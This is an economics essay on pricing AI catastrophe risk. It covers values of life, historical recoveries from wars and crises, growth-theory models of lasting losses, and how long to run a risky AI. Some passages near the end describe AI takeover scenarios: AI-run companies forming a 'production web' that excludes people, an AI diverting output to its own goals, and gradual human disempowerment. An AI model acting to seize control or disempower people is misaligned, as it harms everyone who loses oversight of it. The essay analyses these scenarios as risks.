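Studies that multiply the number of deaths by a value of life assume that human extinction is as bad as the sum of all individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's study, Chevalier (2025) questions whether societies behave as if they believed this, using the example of defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

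Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, and halved the annual risk of an asteroid devastating the country from 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, this reduction saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, the value of a life after ten of its remaining years have passed. If the protection lasts longer than ten years, the spending implies an even lower value per life.

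Low spending does not prove that people care less about extinction than about ordinary deaths. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether a government spends enough on a very small risk, and this would be harder still for AI, where even experts disagree about the probability. Governments also have a reason to let others pay, since a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else for free, whereas a person who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly reduced their own risk. The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend.

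Another difficulty is that economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, and hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Jones allows for part of this, because each remaining dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as people spend more on safety. When that spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, a dollar of consumption is worth about 1.4 times as much as it would be with no such spending. But Jones still takes the value of life from evidence on small risks.

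The figure also depends on income. Chevalier notes that estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States, so an analyst who added up national values would count a European's death as about half an American's. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting only American deaths, which excludes about 96% of the victims.

A budget implies an exchange rate between lives and output, even if some readers object to setting one. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $400 billion and save 181,500 American lives in expectation, so anyone who accepts it is willing to pay at least $2.2 million per life, before discounting. An analyst can make the trade-off clearer by reporting deaths and lost output separately and combining them only at the end. This matters most for a disaster that kills many people and also damages the economy, because a single total would not show how much of it came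 from an assumption about growth.

Lashkari raises the same question about extinction and individual deaths, and adds that an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. It could mean mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power, or the loss of fulfilling work, and a value of life does not measure these losses. Lashkari also asks what people should do if they can't assign a probability to extinction. If they plan for the highest probability they consider plausible, they may spend far more. In Jones's model, with consistent units, moving from a 1% risk to a 10% risk raises the best level of spending from nothing to 15.8% of GDP.

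### Counting people who are not yet born

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. One variation adds a future population as large as the present one and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because a newborn has more years ahead. This raises the published result from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and the simulation average from 8.1% to 18.4%. It also halves the share of simulation runs with a result of zero.

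With consistent units, the same variation raises the best level of spending from zero to about 5% of GDP. If the future population were ten times the present one, the figure would be about 27%. Concern for future people is therefore enough to justify large spending even at a 1% risk, but the amount depends heavily on how many future people an analyst counts, which the economics does not determine.

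The infinite sums in the growth table also count future people, because they include centuries after everyone now alive has died. At γ = 2, ending the sum after 40 years lowers the loss from over 600 years of consumption to about 210, a larger change than any choice of growth rate makes.

A policy based on the value of future generations could mean cutting pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley expect voters would remove a government that tried this, and they argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let governments fund projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, up to what people alive today are willing to pay.

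## How economies have recovered from wars, crises and natural disasters

An AI catastrophe would be a large shock, closer in size to a war, banking crisis or natural disaster than to a hot year. Economists have tracked output for years after hundreds of wars, crises and disasters.

Output can also follow a fourth path, beyond the three in the power-grid example, in which it regains only part of its loss and stays below its old path. Even among banking and currency crises, outcomes have varied widely. Turkey eventually returned to its earlier path after its crisis in 2000. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 regained their old growth rates but not the lost output. Thailand after 1997 kept growing more slowly than before.

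### When buildings and machines are lost

US bombing in the Second World War hit 66 Japanese cities and destroyed 2.2 million buildings. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein use the bombing to test whether a temporary shock can permanently change the relative size of cities. They find that the worst-hit cities regained their size relative to the others. City populations took about two decades to return to their pre-war trends, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained both its share of the country's manufacturing and the particular industries it had before.

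These studies compare Japanese cities with one another, so they cannot detect a loss that all of Japan shared. A city can also regain its population through migration, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Hsiang and Jina found no recovery in national income after tropical cyclones. They reconstructed every country's exposure to cyclones from 1950 to 2008 and used year-to-year variation in strikes to estimate the effect on later incomes. A cyclone event at the 90th percentile of severity leaves income per person 7.4% lower two decades later, which they equate to losing 3.7 years of average development. They reject both the hypothesis that rebuilding causes a boom and the hypothesis that income returns to its old trend.

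The cyclone loss builds up gradually, lowering growth by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year. Few people would notice such a small shortfall or connect it with a storm many years earlier. Twenty years of data are not enough to establish whether the gap eventually stops widening, so the result is at least a lasting level loss.

The two sets of findings are compatible because one concerns where people live and the other concerns how much they earn. A bombed city can regain its population while the country is still poorer than it would have been without the war.

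### Wars and depressions

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, searched long national records of consumption and GDP for falls of at least 10% from peak to trough. They found 95 in consumption across 24 countries and 152 in GDP across 36 countries. The average fall was 21–22% and lasted three and a half years.

A peak-to-trough figure leaves out whatever happens after the trough. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, used the same consumption data to estimate how much of the fall countries later regain. Their model divides the logarithm of consumption into a potential level, a temporary gap and noise. Leaving out some small random terms, the first two parts follow

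potential(t) = potential(t−1) + normal growth + θ(t)

gap(t) = k × gap(t−1) + φ(t) − θ(t)

In each disaster year, φ is the immediate shock to consumption and θ is the change in its potential level; both are zero in normal years. The gap between consumption and its potential level closes at a speed set by k, which is below 1, so only the θ's affect consumption in the long run. Consumption recovers fully if θ is zero throughout and not at all if θ equals φ.

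Nakamura and colleagues estimate that during a disaster, the temporary shock to consumption (φ) averages −11.1% a year and the permanent shock (θ) averages −2.5%. In a typical disaster lasting six years, consumption falls 27% below its old path and later recovers to 14% below it, so countries regain about half the loss.

Most of the cost comes from the half of the loss that lasts. If the discount rate exceeds growth by 2 percentage points, a typical disaster costs between seven and eight years of present consumption, and the part that people later regain accounts for only about one of those years.

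The estimated share of the fall that economies regain depends on the model, but estimates of the lasting loss have varied less. In a draft with the same title, Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues (2008) estimated an average fall of 19%, two thirds of it permanent. That is a lasting loss of about 13%, close to the later estimate of 14%, even though the estimated share regained rose from a third to a half.

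Lasting losses vary widely between countries. The model estimates that the Second World War lowered consumption in France by about 7% in the long run, which is typical of many European countries. For South Korea, it treats 1940 to 1960 as one disaster, covering the world war and the Korean War, with a lasting loss of 48%. Nakamura and colleagues describe large permanent losses as typical of the Asian countries in their sample, which also include Japan and Taiwan. In the United States, the Great Depression lowered consumption by 26% at first and 14% in the long run.

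The estimates for the world wars depend on how the model treats the postwar boom. Many countries grew very fast for about 25 years after 1945, and the model gives each country a separate normal growth rate for 1946 to 1972. If part of that boom was recovery from the war, the model understates the recovery. This matters especially for Japan, where growth was exceptionally fast.

The equations also rule out a lasting growth loss, because a disaster can shift potential consumption but cannot change normal growth after the disaster ends. The study therefore measures how much of a loss is temporary and how much is a lasting level loss. It does not test whether disasters slow growth permanently.

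Civil wars kill people, wreck buildings and break institutions at the same time. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounds after them. But Mueller (2012), in a comment on the paper, showed that the way they had coded civil wars misrepresented the damage. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18%, more than any other kind of crisis in the paper.

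### When banks or governments fail

Output usually fails to return to its earlier trend after a banking crisis, even though the crisis destroys no factories. Cerra and Saxena studied 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. They related each year's growth to growth in earlier years and to whether a crisis had occurred, then projected the effect forward. The lasting loss was about 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and 10% after a banking crisis. When both occurred together, it was 15%. Some kinds of political crisis also left lasting losses.

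Their method could make a temporary loss look permanent. It assumes that the effect of a crisis fades at the same speed as that of any other shock to output, and many ordinary shocks, such as a slowdown in productivity, fade very slowly. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* (Teulings and Zubanov, 2010) gives an example in which a crisis does all its damage in one year, but the usual method wrongly implies that only a little over a third of the damage disappears each year.

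Teulings and Zubanov avoided this by estimating output separately at each number of years after a crisis. They also corrected an opposite bias, in which later crises in the same country make losses look too small. Their data cover 99 countries and 89 banking crises between 1974 and 2001. The average loss after five years is still about 10%, though it is 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere. The published version of *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* reports an average loss of just under 10% after ten years, with little sign of recovery.

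Ten years of data may not be enough to show that a loss is permanent. If a 10% loss shrank each year by 2% of what remained, it would still be 8.2% after a decade, which is hard to distinguish from no recovery in such noisy data. But with a discount rate 2 percentage points above growth, the present value of the shrinking loss would be half that of a permanent one. Unemployment in Europe stayed high for so long after the crises of the 1970s that some economists thought the rise might be permanent, but it later fell substantially. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) describe this episode in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a survey of research on lasting damage from recessions.

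The word "recovery" can also cause confusion because it often means a return to the old level of income, not to the old growth path. Cerra and colleagues cite a study by Reinhart and Rogoff of 100 severe banking crises, in which income per person took eight years on average to return to its pre-crisis level. If income would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it would still be about 15% below its old path then.

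Official estimates can also hide the loss. Governments often judge a recovery by comparing output with "potential" output, the amount the economy could produce at normal capacity. According to *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018), the gap between the two in the US closed after the 2008 financial crisis mainly because economists lowered their estimates of potential output. Output had not returned to the path economists had expected before the crisis.

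Germany offers a rough comparison between physical damage and damage to institutions. Allied bombing hit cities in both the east and the west. Broadstreet describes research by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that the populations of West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, but those of East German cities did not. Institutions probably explain part of the difference, since the east had a planned economy after the war while the west had a market economy. But the two halves also differed in other ways, including the many people who left the east for the west.

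### Lost skills and research

Economists use the term *hysteresis* for the permanent effects a temporary crisis can have, and they have several explanations for it. Workers lose skills during long unemployment, and some stop looking for jobs. Companies invest less, and they cut research when sales fall, which delays discoveries. If research then returns to its old pace, the result is a lasting level loss.

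Evidence from the United States suggests that lasting output losses come more from lost work and investment than from lost technology. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* isolates falls in demand that permanently lowered US output. Employment and investment stayed lower, but output per worker was largely unaffected, and the damage fell mostly on the least productive workers. The question is not settled, because Cerra and colleagues also cite studies in which weaker productivity explains part of the lasting loss.

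None of these crises destroyed the world's stock of technical knowledge. It would have been much harder for particular industries to return to bombed Japanese cities if the designs and the people who understood them had disappeared everywhere. The evidence on lost knowledge is therefore about delayed research and unused skills, which are much milder forms of damage.

### How common lasting losses are

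The main estimates come from different kinds of damage and measure different things:

| Study | Disaster | Main damage | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Weinstein | Bombed Japanese cities | Buildings and people | No lasting change in relative population |
| Hsiang and Jina | Severe cyclone | Buildings and infrastructure | 7.4% of income after 20 years |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Mostly world wars and the Great Depression | Mixed | 27% of consumption at first, 14% in the long run |
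| Mueller | Civil war | People, buildings and institutions | 18% of output |
| *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* | Banking crisis | Finance | Just under 10% of output after 10 years |

Lasting level losses are common even after ordinary recessions. *Inflation and Activity* (Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, 2015) examined 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies over about 50 years. It compared each country's output three to seven years after a recession ended with a continuation of its pre-recession trend. To avoid exaggerating the gap, it estimated the trend without at least the last two years before each recession, when the economy might have been booming, and lowered the trend to allow for statistical error and the general slowdown in growth since the 1960s.

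Output remained below the adjusted trend after about two thirds of recessions, and in half of those cases the gap was still widening.

A recession does not necessarily cause the weakness that follows it. An oil shock can do both immediate and lasting harm, and a recession can start because people correctly expect slower growth and cut their spending. Blanchard and colleagues therefore looked at recessions that central banks had deliberately caused to reduce inflation, where these explanations are less likely. Nearly two thirds of those recessions were also followed by lower output.

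A gap in output that widens for only a few years is weak evidence of a lasting growth loss, since investment may still be adjusting. After the 2008 crisis, Ball compared estimates of potential output in 23 countries with the path expected in 2007. Cerra and colleagues report that the average loss was 8.4% and that potential output in the worst-hit countries was also growing more slowly. But US productivity growth had begun to slow before the crisis, so some of the shortfall from earlier forecasts probably had another cause.

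Repeated level losses can still lower a country's average growth. In the model of Nakamura and colleagues, a country has a 2.8% chance each year of entering a disaster. If each disaster lasts six years and permanently removes 14% of consumption, average growth is nearly 0.4 percentage points lower than without disasters. Cerra and Saxena think deeper and more frequent crises explain much of why poor countries have not caught up with rich ones.

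These studies contain no clear case of a lasting growth loss for the world as a whole. The worst global disaster they cover, the Second World War, was followed by a quarter-century of unusually fast growth in many countries. Growth has slowed in most advanced economies since the 1960s, but Blanchard and colleagues attribute much of that decline to causes other than recessions and remove it before measuring the damage. If repeated crises did contribute to the slowdown, this adjustment would hide their effect. We also can't observe how the world economy would have grown without the wars.

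Covid-19 could be an informative case because it reached nearly every country but left buildings and machines intact. *Implications of Major Adverse Events on Productivity*, a World Bank study from early in the pandemic, warned of large and persistent damage to world productivity. The study based this warning on earlier disasters, before anyone could observe the recovery from Covid-19.

### Outside help and missing cases

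Almost every recovery in these studies happened while other countries were still functioning normally. A country with a failed banking system could sell its goods abroad, borrow from foreigners and buy machines it could not make. Even the world wars left some economies in fairly good condition. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that when a worldwide disaster begins, each country has a 62% chance of being drawn in, so more than a third escape. The United States, the largest economy, had no consumption disaster during the Second World War and could supply goods, loans and technology afterwards.

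We can infer little from historical recovery rates about what would happen if every major economy were badly damaged at once. The 2008 crisis hit most advanced economies together, and Ball's estimate of the average loss, 8.4%, is somewhat larger than the 6% that Teulings and Zubanov found after banking crises outside Africa. But the studies use different methods, and trade and technology survived in 2008, so the comparison is only very weak evidence about a far worse disaster.

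The worst national disasters are the most likely to be missing from the data. The estimate that countries regain half their losses is based on consumption data from countries with unbroken annual figures going back to before the First World War. Only 24 countries qualify, and 17 of them belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Russia, China, India and every African country are absent.

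This rule avoids a problem in some older data sets, which filled wartime gaps by drawing a smooth line between the years before and after. That can hide the depth of a collapse. But countries often stopped keeping records because of war, revolution or state failure, so excluding countries with gaps probably makes disasters look smaller and recovery more common than they were. Cerra and Saxena cover many more countries, but their data begin in 1960, after both world wars.

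A few missing cases could change the average considerably. Suppose that for every nine disasters in the sample, one more was missing because it ended the country's records, and that it left consumption permanently 80% lower. Including these cases would raise the average lasting loss from 14% to about 21%. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, and a society that disappeared entirely would leave no later consumption to measure.

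## Whether an AI catastrophe that people survive would cut output or growth

No recorded disaster has crippled every major economy at once, so the historical record can't show whether an AI catastrophe would permanently slow growth. Growth theory gives a partial answer, which depends on what part of the economy the catastrophe damages.

A disaster that people survive could harm the economy by killing many people or by destroying infrastructure, knowledge, or institutions. It could also lead governments to ban advanced AI permanently, or leave people without control of the economy.

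### Destroyed machines and buildings

Suppose an AI-run attack destroyed half the world's capital, including power stations, factories and roads. Output would fall by 19% under DICE's production function, about as much as in the power-grid example. People would still know how to rebuild what they had lost. If they kept investing the same share of output, with 6% of capital wearing out each year and normal growth of 2% a year, output would be 10% below its old path after ten years, 6% after twenty and 1% after fifty.

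This loss is temporary, though output recovers slowly. With r − g at 2%, it equals about 2.3 years of present consumption, a quarter of the loss if the same fall in output were permanent. Nath and colleagues cite two studies, one by Casey and colleagues, with the general result that capital determines how an economy recovers from a temporary shock, while productivity drives long-run growth.

The formula may understate the initial fall in output. It assumes that workers and the remaining machines can partly make up for missing machines, which is hard when the power grid is missing. A deeper fall is still temporary unless the shortage lasts long enough to kill people or stop research.

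### Mass death and the supply of ideas

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model a catastrophe that kills some people and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. Their main example is the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 4–5% of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP.

Survivors might be richer at first, because fewer people would share the same machines. If a fifth of the population died and all the capital remained, the DICE formula implies that total output would fall by 14% but output per survivor would rise by 7%. Martin and Pindyck cite research on how plagues can raise welfare over time. But the gain would fade as the machines wore out, and a slower loss may follow because fewer people produce fewer new ideas.

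Any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides, contrasts a barrel of oil, which only one person can use, with the invention of the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19, which everyone can use. A new idea can therefore raise everybody's income, and long-run growth in income per person depends on how fast researchers find new ones. A common way to write this is

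growth rate of A = a × R / A^b

where A is productivity, R is the number of researchers and a is how effective each of them is. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If b is zero, ideas build fully on themselves, and a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant rate for ever. If b is above zero, steady growth requires more and more researchers.

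Suppose a fifth of all researchers die, and their number then follows its old trend from a lower starting point. Growth at first falls from 2% to 1.6% whatever the value of b. If b is zero, growth stays at 1.6%, which is a lasting growth loss. If b is above zero, slower progress uses up the easier ideas more slowly, so growth gradually returns to 2% and the economy is left with a lasting level loss.

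A research effort that keeps shrinking does far more harm. Jones (2022) finds in *The End of Economic Growth?* that when the population keeps falling, living standards stagnate in standard models of this kind, even if ideas build fully on themselves. If growth starts at 2% and the number of researchers falls by 1% each year, productivity never exceeds 7.4 times its present level when b is zero, or 2.2 times when b is 2.

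The next table shows how far productivity falls below its old path of 2% growth. The last column gives the present value of the loss, assuming that r − g is 2% and that consumption moves in line with productivity.

| What happens to research | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Share of consumption lost for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth fewer researchers, b = 2 | 3% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| A fifth fewer researchers, b = 0 | 4% | 18% | 33% | 17% |
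| Research effort shrinks by 1% a year, b = 2 | 4% | 41% | 75% | 34% |

After a decade, the three economies are nearly identical. Changing only b then multiplies the loss from the same number of deaths by about 2.4.

The loss could be smaller than the table shows for two reasons. First, the population might return to its old path after the disaster, in which case the level loss at b = 2 would eventually disappear. In Martin and Pindyck's model the population does not return to that path, because the survivors' numbers grow only at the old rate. Second, growth might have slowed even without a disaster. Jones points out that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, so the world's population may be heading for a long decline.

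The deaths would usually matter more than the lost ideas. Martin and Pindyck report that the value of a statistical life averages about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At that rate, a 5% risk of death is as bad as losing 35% of lifetime consumption, slightly more than the largest loss in the table. But lost growth matters more to an analyst who counts future generations, because everyone born after the disaster bears it.

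### Lost knowledge, weaker institutions and the frontier

A disaster could destroy knowledge directly, by wiping out records or killing the few people who understand a technology. If b is above zero, researchers gradually recover this loss, because ideas are easier to find when less is known and there are more researchers than when the world last knew so little. With b at 2 and the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, a loss of knowledge that lowers productivity by a fifth leaves productivity 13% below its old path after ten years and 2.5% below after fifty.

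Institutions such as universities, courts and patent offices affect the effectiveness of each researcher, *a*. A permanent fall in *a* does the same harm as a permanent fall in the number of researchers.

| Damage | New ideas get harder to find (b above 0) | Ideas build fully on themselves (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the stock of knowledge disappears | Temporary loss | Lasting level loss |
| Research is permanently smaller or less effective | Lasting level loss | Lasting growth loss |
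| Research keeps shrinking | Growth ends | Growth ends |

A single country can soften all of these losses by borrowing technology from abroad, which is why climate damage to one country's growth fades while others keep innovating. A worldwide AI disaster could hit the leading economies, which have no one more advanced to borrow from. If a few economies produce most new technology, a collapse in those alone would slow progress everywhere.

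Damage to the technological frontier does not necessarily lower growth permanently. In Nath and colleagues' equation for frontier technology, ideas build fully on themselves, so a permanent fall in the efficiency of innovation lowers growth permanently. If ideas build on themselves less than fully (b above zero), the same fall permanently lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, even though it affects the whole world. Growth slows permanently only if ideas build fully on themselves or research effort keeps shrinking.

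Economists have not settled the value of b. In a tweet included in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, summarises a calculation in which temporary forces account for about 1.7 points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. If that is right, growth would slow substantially even without a disaster, so there is less growth for a disaster to destroy. But the calculation belongs to a line of work that assumes b is above zero, so it isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

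### What survivors would still have

The best argument against a lasting loss of growth is that survivors would keep most of what makes an economy productive. One surviving copy of a textbook or a chip design would be enough for the whole world. Using it would take skilled people, but most of them would survive even a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, and they could teach others.

Survivors might also keep their AI systems. In Growiec and Prettner's model, human thinking scales with population, while software's work scales with computing power. If AI did most of the world's research, mass death would barely reduce R, and survivors could restore lost research capacity by building more computers, so growth could continue even if the population were shrinking.

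This argument weakens as people rely more on AI. Growiec and Prettner expect that in a fully automated economy people would no longer understand new technology, and that AI would have replaced ordinary machines with factories and computers that nobody could run or maintain without it. If the AI then stopped working, the survivors' books would describe an older economy and their machines would be useless. The world would have lost capital, knowledge and most of its research effort at once. The same disaster might therefore cause a temporary loss today but a lasting one after full automation.

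Survivors might also refuse to use AI even if it still worked. After AI had caused a catastrophe, they would have good reason not to trust it with their laboratories and power stations.

### A permanent ban on advanced AI

A ban on AI would not necessarily reduce output. The economy could keep growing at 2% a year, as it did before, and national accounts would show no damage. The loss is the extra output that AI would have produced, so its size and shape depend on a forecast of AI rather than on what happened in the disaster.

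Those forecasts differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds several growth scenarios from other people's estimates. In the lowest, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds a total of 1.25% to output over ten years. In another, it adds 7% over ten years, and growth then returns to its historical rate of 2.07% a year. In a faster scenario, growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year and stays there from 2045. Aschenbrenner considers growth of 30% a year or more possible by the end of the decade.

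If AI would have raised output by 7% without changing growth after that, a permanent ban would cause a lasting level loss of about 6.5%. Acemoglu's estimate implies a loss of little more than 1%. If AI would have raised growth to 18%, the ban would cause a lasting growth loss of 16 percentage points, far larger than any in the climate literature.

A ban might also only delay AI. If governments repealed it after thirty years, once safety research had advanced, AI would then raise output along roughly the same path as it would have without the ban, but thirty years later. Counting the ban as permanent would greatly overstate its cost in the scenarios with fast growth.

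### How existing estimates make the choice

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to price. Their estimates for some of the disasters that people survive are:

| Scenario | What they use as the price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of economic dislocation | Fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 | $16.7 trillion |
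| Blackouts in the US and the EU | Value of 5–15% of electricity demand over three months | $2.3 trillion |
| AI locks people out of US hospitals, ports and banks | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion |
| Release of biological weapons | Economic impact of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of the world | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion |
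| Conflict between the US and China | 1–10% of world output | $5.5 trillion |

The dislocation estimate shows how much the assumed path of output matters. World output fell by about 15% in the first three years of the Great Depression, so the estimate takes 15% of the $111.3 trillion that the world produces in a year, which is $16.7 trillion. It counts this loss only once, although the scenario lasts decades. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and call the estimate extremely conservative.

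If output stayed 15% below its old path for twenty years, the present value of the loss would be about $275 trillion with r − g at 2%. If output never returned to that path, the loss would be about $835 trillion, fifty times the published figure, even if growth did not slow. That is more than the $543.5 trillion Stix and colleagues assign to human extinction, which suggests that their extinction figure is also far too low.

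The other estimates cover different kinds of damage, so ranking them by size can mislead. The blackout figure covers only the electricity that people need but can't get during those three months. The hurricane figure covers storm damage but not the income that Hsiang and Jina found countries keep losing for decades after a severe cyclone. For the deadliest pandemic, Stix and colleagues count deaths but not the survivors' lost output, and they value each death at one two-hundredth of the usual US figure.

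They also use a single economic estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how long it lasts. A deep loss that lasts a year and a shallow one that lasts decades can therefore receive the same scores for severity and persistence. That is enough for a rough ranking, but a cost-benefit analysis would need a separate estimate of each.

In their 2015 study, Martin and Pindyck assume that each catastrophe permanently lowers the level of consumption by some percentage but leaves its growth rate unchanged. A referee suggested expressing the benefits of prevention in terms of growth instead. Martin and Pindyck thought this reasonable but kept to levels because that was the convention.

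In Martin and Pindyck's model, preventing one large catastrophe can make it less worthwhile to prevent another. If both the harm and the cost of preventing it reduced growth, this interaction would disappear, and governments could judge each project separately by whether its benefit exceeded its cost. Martin and Pindyck find it much less plausible that prevention would reduce growth than that it would reduce consumption.

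Their model also allows catastrophes to recur, which makes repeated level losses equivalent to a growth loss. Suppose that each year there is a probability q of a disaster that permanently removes a share D of consumption. With γ = 2, people would give up the same share of consumption to eliminate this risk as to prevent a permanent growth loss of

κ = q × D / (1 − D)

If a disaster that removes a fifth of consumption has a 1% chance of happening each year, κ is 0.25 percentage points. With ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, avoiding the risk is worth 8.3% of consumption forever. If AI disasters recur for as long as people use the technology, level losses alone can therefore cost as much as a growth loss. This doesn't apply to a disaster that can happen only once.

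### When output grows but people lose control

Stix and colleagues take their scenario of decades of dislocation from a story in which AI-run companies form a "production web" that no longer needs people. The dislocation begins when humanity shuts the web down, and output might keep rising if nobody did. Measured by total output, the loss would therefore be $16.7 trillion if people regained control and zero if they never did.

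In Growiec and Prettner's equations, an AI that has taken over divides output between human consumption, investment and goods that serve its own goals. Output can therefore grow while human consumption does not. Suppose output grows by 10% a year but human consumption stays constant, starting at 75% of output. After fifty years output is 117 times as large, and people receive 0.6% of it. Their consumption is 63% below where 2% annual growth would have taken it. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, losing that 2% growth permanently is as bad for people as losing two thirds of their consumption for ever.

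Measuring human consumption instead of output solves only part of the problem. An AI might give people plenty to consume while taking away any say in how they live, and consumption wouldn't measure that loss either.

Ord avoids this difficulty by plotting humanity's value over time rather than its output. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and Ord names four idealised ways to increase it. An *advancement* makes the whole future happen earlier, and a *speed-up* makes it unfold faster. A *gain* adds a fixed amount of value at every moment, while an *enhancement* multiplies value by a fixed factor. Preventing extinction changes how long the curve lasts. A disaster can reverse any of these improvements.

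In a steadily growing economy, a lasting level loss looks the same whether output is delayed or reduced by a fixed share. The two differ once growth stops. If output eventually reaches a ceiling, a delay causes no further loss after both paths reach it, whereas a permanent reduction of a fifth continues for as long as people exist. Losing machines or knowledge may cause only a delay. Permanent loss of control is more likely to lower the output curve, even if output reaches its ceiling early. Ord also considers the chance that humanity's values will become locked in at some stage, which could make a lower path permanent.

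Economists don't yet have a good way to measure that height. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that once machines can do most cognitive work, an economy might produce more while weakening people's health, trust and control over their own lives. Ruan would keep GDP as a partial signal and judge progress by whether people have lasting abilities to live well.

Ruan deliberately offers no formula for this measure, so nobody can yet use it in a cost-benefit analysis. It also conflicts with the usual calculation of break-even spending, which assumes that some amount of consumption can compensate for any loss. Ruan holds that beyond certain critical thresholds, gains of one kind can't make up for losses of another, so no amount of extra output would compensate people who had lost too much control.

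A gradual loss of control raises a further problem because no single event marks the start of the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives permanent disempowerment without an acute disaster a separate probability from that of a catastrophe. An analyst who multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by its cost will omit this outcome, whether they model the damage as a loss of output or of growth.

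## When safety measures themselves slow growth

Break-even spending calculations express the cost of safety as a share of consumption. But many proposals for AI would slow the technology down, so part of their cost would be slower growth. Moore and Diaz acknowledged that their climate model leaves out this kind of cost. Martin and Pindyck assume that prevention reduces consumption but not growth. That assumption is harder to accept for AI, because the technology that might cause the catastrophe might also speed up growth.

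### Money, delay and a slower pace

In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House committing them to safety controls and audits, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that he thinks this could gain a year or two for research and testing. Slower development delays AI progress, whereas the main cost of audits is money.

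Suppose AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year. If people spend 1% of consumption on safety for ten years, the loss is temporary, because consumption then returns to the path it would have followed without the spending. If they delay AI by one year, and the economy grows by 2% in the meantime, consumption stays about 8% below that path permanently, which is a level loss. If they permanently slow AI so that growth is 9%, the result is a growth loss, with consumption 1% below the path after one year, 10% after ten and 39% after fifty.

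Whether a safety measure reduces the level of output or its growth rate depends on the details. A safety programme that never ends causes a lasting level loss. A programme also slows growth while it lasts if it hires away researchers who would otherwise have produced new ideas. Delaying AI causes a lasting loss only if AI would have kept growth high indefinitely. If the gains from AI are finite, people still get all of them, but later.

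### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People then switch the AI off, and consumption stays forever at the level it has reached.

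Write v(c) for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when consumption is c. Another year of AI raises consumption in every later year by the proportion g, but with probability δ people lose all those years, each worth v(c). They should therefore continue until

v(c) = g / δ

The discount rate and the size of the population cancel out, because they affect both sides equally.

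With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today it is worth about six. How much richer they must become before it is worth ten depends on the curvature of utility:

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

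With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c when today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's level. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. People with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, while people with γ = 2 should stop once the risk reaches 4%.

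If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the yearly risk accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%.

People with different incomes would also disagree. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. They would accept the 2% risk until their consumption reached about 86% of today's US average. A decision about AI affects everyone, so a rule based on American incomes may be too cautious for most of the world.

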